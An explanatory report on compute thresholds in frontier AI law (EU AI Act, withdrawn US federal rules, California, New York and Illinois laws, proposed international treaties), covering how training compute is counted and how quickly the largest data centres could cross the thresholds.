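# Compute thresholds for frontier AI, and whether pooling GPUs would reach them sooner

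## What is training compute, and how is it measured?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that it grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Governments have started to use it in law to identify the most advanced models, often called frontier AI. These laws set a compute threshold, usually 10^25 or 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros), and apply to models whose training took more than that.

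How soon a developer reaches such a threshold depends on how many chips it can use to train one model. Those chips are usually in one data centre, connected by a fast internal network. In principle they could be spread across several sites or owners, and pooling them might bring the threshold closer. All of this matters only to the extent that training compute predicts what a model can do, an assumption that has good evidence but also some well-known weaknesses. Training compute is also harder to count than a single round number makes it look.

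### What the operations are

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed scheme for combining them with an input. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly more accurate. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as maths or coding problems, and the program adjusts the parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely.

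Nearly all the work in both stages consists of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Each multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Floating-point is the format in which computers store numbers with a decimal point. A FLOP is a unit of work, while FLOP/s is a unit of speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In the same analogy, FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

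Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an older graphics processing unit (GPU) from the chip designer Nvidia. Its top speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so running at that speed for a week it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a single A100 would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### Counting from the model

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the length of its training text can estimate the compute with one multiplication:

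C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the computer makes a prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, it works out how to change the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass takes more because the computer has to calculate, for each layer of the network, how the error depends on that layer's parameters and, separately, how it depends on that layer's inputs. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

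The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) calculate the training compute of several small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model took nearly twice the compute, so a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute.

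The formula leaves out some of the work a model does in comparing the tokens of a text with one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission is usually minor. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, checked it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. But only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts, and a developer who trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would need the detailed calculation.

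### Counting from the chips

The other method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

C = n × p × u × T

Here n is the number of chips, p the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, T the training time in seconds, and u the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Utilisation is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for the research group's model database, gives a usual range of 30–50% for large runs; Erben and colleagues give 20–60%.

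In one of the Commission's examples, a developer reported 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The two methods agree fairly well when both can be used. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and take the geometric mean. The Commission is less strict and lets a provider use any method, provided it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

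The better method depends on who is counting. Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it can, because outsiders mostly have to guess the utilisation, and its dataset has utilisation figures for only 22 models. A regulator might prefer to count from the chips, because developers guard their architecture and training data more closely than their chip numbers, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm roughly how many were used.

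### From compute to time

Rearranged, the hardware formula gives the time a run takes:

T = C / (n × p × u)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format, so at 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million GPU-days (one GPU-day is one GPU running for a day). Spread over 100,000 H100s, the run would take about 29 days.

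| Training compute | GPU-days on H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | 7.9 years | 290 days |

*All figures assume 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation.*

The estimate changes in proportion to each input. At 30% utilisation the 29 days become 39, and at 50% they become 23. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 67 days at 40% utilisation. That fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as normal for leading models.

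Doubling the number of chips halves training time only if utilisation stays the same. That is a roughly fair assumption inside one well-built data centre, but it is the main uncertainty when chips are hundreds of kilometres apart.

### The H100-equivalent

Data centres hold a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's cumulative total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The 100,000 chips in the table are less than 1% of that total.

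This comparison is based on specifications, and two chips with the same peak speed can perform quite differently in a real training run if one has faster memory or better network links. The chip counts are also estimates, since manufacturers seldom publish exact sales, and most of Epoch AI's figures could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

### Where counts go wrong

Computers can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. The Commission and Epoch AI both count all operations equally, whatever the format, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on the same H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in about half the time, if utilisation stays the same. The resulting model may not be as good, although Erben and colleagues report that going from 32-bit to 16-bit reduces quality very little at an equal number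 of operations. An outsider who assumes the wrong format when estimating compute from hardware will be off by a factor of two or more.

Training compute is also easy to miscalculate for sparse models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the formula should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. For example, if a model has a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, the correct count is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both of the common thresholds. Counting all trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both.

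RL makes the simple formula less reliable. The model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, which takes additional forward passes, and many attempts may teach it little or nothing. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to figures in Erben and colleagues, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

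For language models, the stages after pretraining used to take little compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put them at around 1% of pretraining compute, with 14% the largest case they knew of, so they recommended leaving them out of the total. That advice is now dated, because developers have since put much more effort into using RL to train models to reason. In 2025, Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only developer of such models to have published details of its methods and compute. There seems to be no good public figure for RL's share of the compute used to train a current frontier model. The Commission includes the later stages in the total.

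Sources differ on whether training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts this compute if the data are not public, including the compute for discarded samples. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for data that a developer could reuse for other models, though they acknowledge that the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. They and the Commission also differ on models assembled from existing ones. If a developer merges ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest constituent, for a total of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines include the compute behind the combined weights, which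 would seem to make the total 10^26 FLOP.

Measures of training compute mostly exclude failed runs. The Commission exempts exploratory research, even where it leads to better training methods, and synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards. Erben and colleagues likewise count only the final run and ignore abandoned branches. The official total can therefore be far below the compute a developer used over the whole project. Successful runs also lose time to hardware failures, which occur about every 30 minutes with 100,000 GPUs.

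Secrecy is a bigger problem than any of these. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence. It puts a 90% probability on a "confident" estimate being within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the training time. A speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has a 90% range of about 10^24 to nearly 10^27 FLOP. When hardware and model details are both missing, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from a model's benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study whether compute predicts scores, because they were derived from the scores.

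A developer can usually tell from its own logs whether a model exceeds a threshold, though outsiders often cannot. A 30% error in the developer's estimate is small compared with the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26.

### What it costs

Under the table's assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour in an index of transactions and a median advertised rate of $3.53, both for mid-October 2026. At those prices, 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $190 million to $245 million, and 10^25 FLOP costs $19 million to $25 million. Using 8-bit arithmetic would cut these costs by about half.

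IntuitionLabs found list prices in the same month ranging from $3.99 an hour at the cloud firms Runpod and Lambda to $6.88 for on-demand use at Amazon. At Amazon's price, 10^26 FLOP would cost $480 million, though a customer renting 100,000 chips would presumably not pay the list price.

An older, much-cited estimate from Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* is lower, at $69 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25 at March 2024 prices. Clark then multiplied these figures by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster problems, which gave $104 million and $10 million. Most of the difference from the 2026 figures arises because Clark assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the chip-hours needed. The rest comes from the rental price, which Clark put at $2 an hour with a bulk discount. At the October 2026 transaction price, Clark's method would give about $95 million for 10^26 FLOP, without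 the allowance for failures. All these figures cover only chip time for the final run, and exclude staff, data and earlier experiments.

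## Which compute thresholds are in use, and where did the numbers come from?

The two main compute thresholds in current law are 10^25 FLOP, used in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, used in California, New York and Illinois. The US federal government also adopted 10^26 in two measures that it has since withdrawn.

| Instrument | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
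|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Sign that a model is general-purpose: duties on documentation and copyright | Apply since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
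| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 FLOP/s in one data centre | Report of the cluster's location and computing power | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 FLOP | Export licence for the parameters of closed models | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; more duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 |
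| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California, plus yearly outside audits | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

### The European Union

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts stricter duties on those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model enters the stricter category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model also enters if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

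The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk.

A provider, usually the developer, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can contest the presumption, but it must base its argument on the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The clearest case would be a model that used a great deal of compute but turned out mediocre. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

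The Commission can also change the number without a new law, through a delegated act that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 requires such a change when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is in the Commission's guidelines, not in the Act. It helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and it applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A draft had set it at 10^22, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, so the final version covers fewer models. The threshold is only indicative, because a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it exceeds the threshold, and a versatile enough model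 may be general-purpose below it.

Of the Commission's two small models compared earlier, the one with 600 million parameters is above this line and the one with 3.8 billion is below it.

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, meaning it trains the model further, becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Often the company will not know how much compute the original training used. In that case, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That much fine-tuning would take about ten days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and ordinary customisation uses far less compute.

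### The withdrawn US federal rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in an actual legal instrument, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters companies would have to report. Until the department did so, the order supplied interim definitions:

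- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second and internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by changing the number format. Developers above the model thresholds had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the model's parameters and how they were protected, and the model's safety test results. Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order did not ban training runs or require licenses for them. President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025.

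The AI Diffusion Framework was an export-control rule that the Biden administration published in its last days. It limited chip exports and introduced a licence requirement for sending the parameters of the most advanced closed models to many countries. A model is closed if its developer has not published the parameters for anyone to download. The threshold was again 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

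### Three state laws

States then began using the federal number. A California bill, SB 1047, used 10^26 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

Under SB 53, anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

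The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but revenue is an odd measure of who can train a frontier model. A new company with no product but a few billion dollars from investors could afford the roughly $200 million in chip time for 10^26 FLOP and still be exempt.

New York arrived at the same test after revising its RAISE Act. The first version covered models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. At today's prices, the cost condition would exclude few models, since nearly every run of that size costs about $100 million or more, even in 8-bit arithmetic. The first version also covered distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's outputs to give them similar abilities. The threshold for these was $5 million in compute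 cost, provided the larger model was itself a frontier model, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*.

In 2026 New York replaced these definitions with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Dropping the distillation rule was significant because a distilled model can inherit much of a frontier model's ability while its own training compute stays far below 10^26.

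Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same compute threshold and revenue test but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audit requirement as the main difference from the other two states. The bill's definition of a "person", in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes a group of persons acting in concert. Several companies that combined their chips to train one model could therefore count as a single developer, though the text does not specify how the revenue test would apply to them.

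All three laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would put its model over the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. The laws' definitions do not mention synthetic data, which the EU counts in some cases, so a model's official total could be higher in the EU than in California.

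It is less clear whether a small firm becomes a frontier developer when it lightly fine-tunes a frontier model that someone else has released. The original run counts towards the model's total, so the result is still a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the small firm would not qualify. SB 1047 had addressed this case directly by treating a fine-tuned version as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

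California's threshold is harder to change than the EU's. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to enact them.

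### Proposals for an international halt

Some researchers want a threshold above which training is illegal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the state-law threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

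A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have published parameters, which nobody can recall once they are downloaded. A treaty could still stop people from improving these models with extensive further training.

The draft treaty counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers cannot lower their total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

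Other proposals are much less strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Besides the treaty draft, these are a "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on speed |
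|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

The speed limit in *Keep the Future Human* restricts how much computation a finished AI system can do per second, as well as how quickly a developer can train it. Aguirre also includes the compute used to train a larger model in the total for any model distilled from it.

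### How the numbers were chosen

Most of these thresholds are based on the size of the largest models when they were set. None is based on a measured level of danger. To measure that, researchers would have to test models of increasing size for a specific dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and see how much compute it took for the ability to appear. No legislature had such a result.

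The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is roughly the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when negotiators settled the Act in late 2023. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. The Act's idea of systemic risk is therefore partly relative. If every model became more capable, the same abilities might no longer count as high-impact, and the Commission could raise the threshold even though the older models were no safer.

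The US order's threshold of 10^26 was just above the training compute of any model known in October 2023, and about five times the estimate for GPT-4. Existing models were therefore exempt, and the reporting duty would begin with the next generation. The order does not explain the figure, which was a stopgap until the Commerce Department produced something better. The order is no longer in effect, but states still use its number. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's, and the definitions in California and New York use the same number with nearly the same wording.

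The order gives no reason for its lower biological threshold either. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences were generally much smaller than language models in 2023, so a limit of 10^26 would have missed all of them. Regulators presumably also thought that a specialised model could be dangerous in biology without being good at anything else.

The Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP is meant to identify versatility, not risk. It corresponds to the compute typically needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and the AI Act's preamble treats that size as a sign of generality. A billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

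The treaty draft's threshold of 10^24 comes closest to a judgement about danger, but it is a cautious guess. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They set the threshold slightly below the compute used for models that were near the frontier in August 2025 and seemed safe, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24, leaving some room for better algorithms. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

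California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, but nothing in the statute connects harm on that scale with 10^26 operations. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

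### Total compute and cluster speed

A limit in FLOP and a limit in FLOP/s apply differently to pooled chips. A model's training compute, measured in FLOP, is the total number of operations used to train it. If half the operations take place in Texas and half in Norway, they count toward the 10^26 threshold just as they would if they had all taken place in one building. Splitting the work may change when the model crosses the threshold, but it does not change whether the law applies.

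The cluster rule in the US order instead measured the theoretical top speed of machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", with a trigger of 10^20 FLOP/s. That is the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 50,000 in 8-bit. Suppose a company owned 120,000 H100s and the government counted in 16-bit. If the chips were all in one data centre, their peak speed would have been 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the company would have had to report them. If they were split evenly between two data centres, neither cluster would have reached the trigger, even if the company used both to train the same model.

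A US company that trained the model would still have had to report it at 10^26 FLOP. Under the order's interim definition, however, an American cloud company would have had to report a foreign customer's training run only if the run needed more than 10^26 operations *and* took place on a cluster that met the speed and location conditions. A foreign developer could in principle have stayed outside that definition by splitting a very large run between two sites.

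Scher and colleagues wrote their cluster definition to prevent this. It covers any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory if the chips are in the same place, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Twenty H100s split between two cities would count as one cluster if they trained one model, however slow the connection. The limit also reinforces the cap on total compute, because even at an optimistic 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

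The drawback is that inspectors can see a building much more easily than a network connection. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, because of their large cooling equipment. The ban on fast clusters in *A Narrow Path* would begin at the same size. A cluster of 100 would fit in a 12-metre container and be hard to identify from above, so enforcing a limit of 16 would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and inspections on the ground.

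None of the EU and state thresholds now in law is based on cluster speed, so a developer that pooled chips across several sites would face the same threshold as one that trained in a single data centre.

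## How quickly can a single data centre cross the thresholds today?

The largest data centre operating in late 2026 could train a model past 10^26 FLOP in about two days, and past the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about five hours, if its operator used every chip for the training run. These times are calculated from estimates of the site's capacity, and nobody is known to have trained a model this way.

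### Fairwater Atlanta in December 2025

*Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), written for Epoch AI, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI took to train the original. The calculation combines Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-4's training compute and training time with its estimate of the site's speed. It uses the chips' speed in 16-bit arithmetic because OpenAI trained GPT-4 that way.

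GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so 23 such runs a month come to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP a day. At that rate, the site would pass 10^25 in 15 hours, 10^26 in about six days, 10^27 in two months and 10^28 in about 20 months.

The hardware formula gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's June 2026 list of record-holding sites puts Fairwater Atlanta at about 370,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about eight days to reach 10^26. Lee's six days imply utilisation of nearly 50%, at the top of the usual range.

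Lee also projected that Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, would probably more than double Atlanta's numbers by the end of 2026. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to have capacity for over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to pass 10^26 in about 15 hours.

Colossus 2 has since beaten its projection, with about four times the capacity Atlanta had in late 2025. Wisconsin looks late, because it would need roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents to do 225 runs a month, and the June list projects about 890,000 there in February 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Wisconsin's completion in the second quarter of 2028.

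### The largest sites in late 2026

Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and four other sites have more than 750,000. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 | Time to 10^28 |
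|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 5 hours | 2 days | 20 days | 200 days |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 7 hours | 2.8 days | 28 days | 280 days |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 818,000 | 8.5 hours | 3.5 days | 35 days | 350 days |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 9 hours | 3.8 days | 38 days | 380 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 9 hours | 3.8 days | 38 days | 380 days |
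| Horinger (Huawei) | about 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |

*Times assume that the whole site trains one model, with 10^15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent (16-bit) and 40% utilisation.*

Colossus 2 would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training, in about half an hour. It would pass the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models in under three minutes.

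The capacities are estimates, mostly based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects its figures for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true values about 80% of the time, so the two-day estimate for Colossus 2 could easily be one and a half days or two and a half.

A bigger problem is the assumption that one model gets the whole site. Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as a single data centre, whether or not a network joins them. Companies also need chips to serve users and run experiments, and some sites have several tenants. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The times in the table are therefore close to minimums. Even so, a tenth of Colossus 2 would pass 10^26 in 20 days.

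These times have fallen quickly. In September 2024 the largest data centre, Colossus 1, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents and would have needed 29 days to reach 10^26. Since August 2024 the record size has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months, so the time to reach any fixed threshold has halved about every seven months. The trend is based on only ten record-holding data centres. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

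Growth in the size of the largest data centre will probably pause, since Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then projects 3.5 million H100-equivalents at QTS Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. At that size, Hyperion would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 19 hours and 10^28 FLOP in about 78 days.

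### How fast the largest training runs are growing

Developers have mostly used the extra capacity for bigger training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The total increase is about 10,000-fold.

That is faster than the single-site record has grown, mostly because training runs have become longer. The time developers spend training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying 3.3 by 1.4 gives 4.6, which is close to 5. The comparison is rough because the site record only goes back to 2024.

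xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since then, it would be close to 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The gap may mean that Grok 4 was well ahead of the trend, or that developers have done larger runs without disclosing their size.

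Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), offers a much lower outside guess of about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the next-generation model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. Colossus 2 could do a run of that size in about a month.

### How many models have crossed

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP as of about mid-2025. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but it could not rule them out. It searched for candidates in benchmark leaderboards, popular downloads and releases from companies with enough hardware. For many of the language models, it had to estimate compute from benchmark results. Such estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute is known, so some models near the threshold may be misclassified.

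Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 brings the total to three. There seems to be no itemised public count for late 2026, and the true numbers are surely higher.

The best-known forecast is by Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started in April 2025 from about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, and projected the totals for the end of 2028:

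| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Their method is to forecast the world's total AI compute and then divide it among models:

1. Total compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold yearly growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023 and a more detailed outside forecast of 3.4-fold, which gets three times the weight.
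2. Developers use 40% of the total to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other work.
3. The largest run each year takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute. In most past years the share was between 10% and 50%, and Kumar and Manning lowered the bottom of the range and favoured smaller shares because they expect more companies to train at the largest scale.
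4. The remaining compute follows the historical pattern, in which models of a given size together receive roughly ten times as much compute as models a tenth as large. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the total.

The simulation then draws models of each size until it has used up the compute for that size, and counts how many exceed each threshold.

The pattern in step 4 explains why the counts accelerate. If each tenfold size range receives ten times the total compute of the range below it, each must contain about the same number of new models. Two of these ranges lie above 10^25 FLOP when the largest run is 10^27, and three when it is 10^28. The count would grow far less under a threshold that moved with the frontier. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays between 14 and 16 a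 year through 2028.

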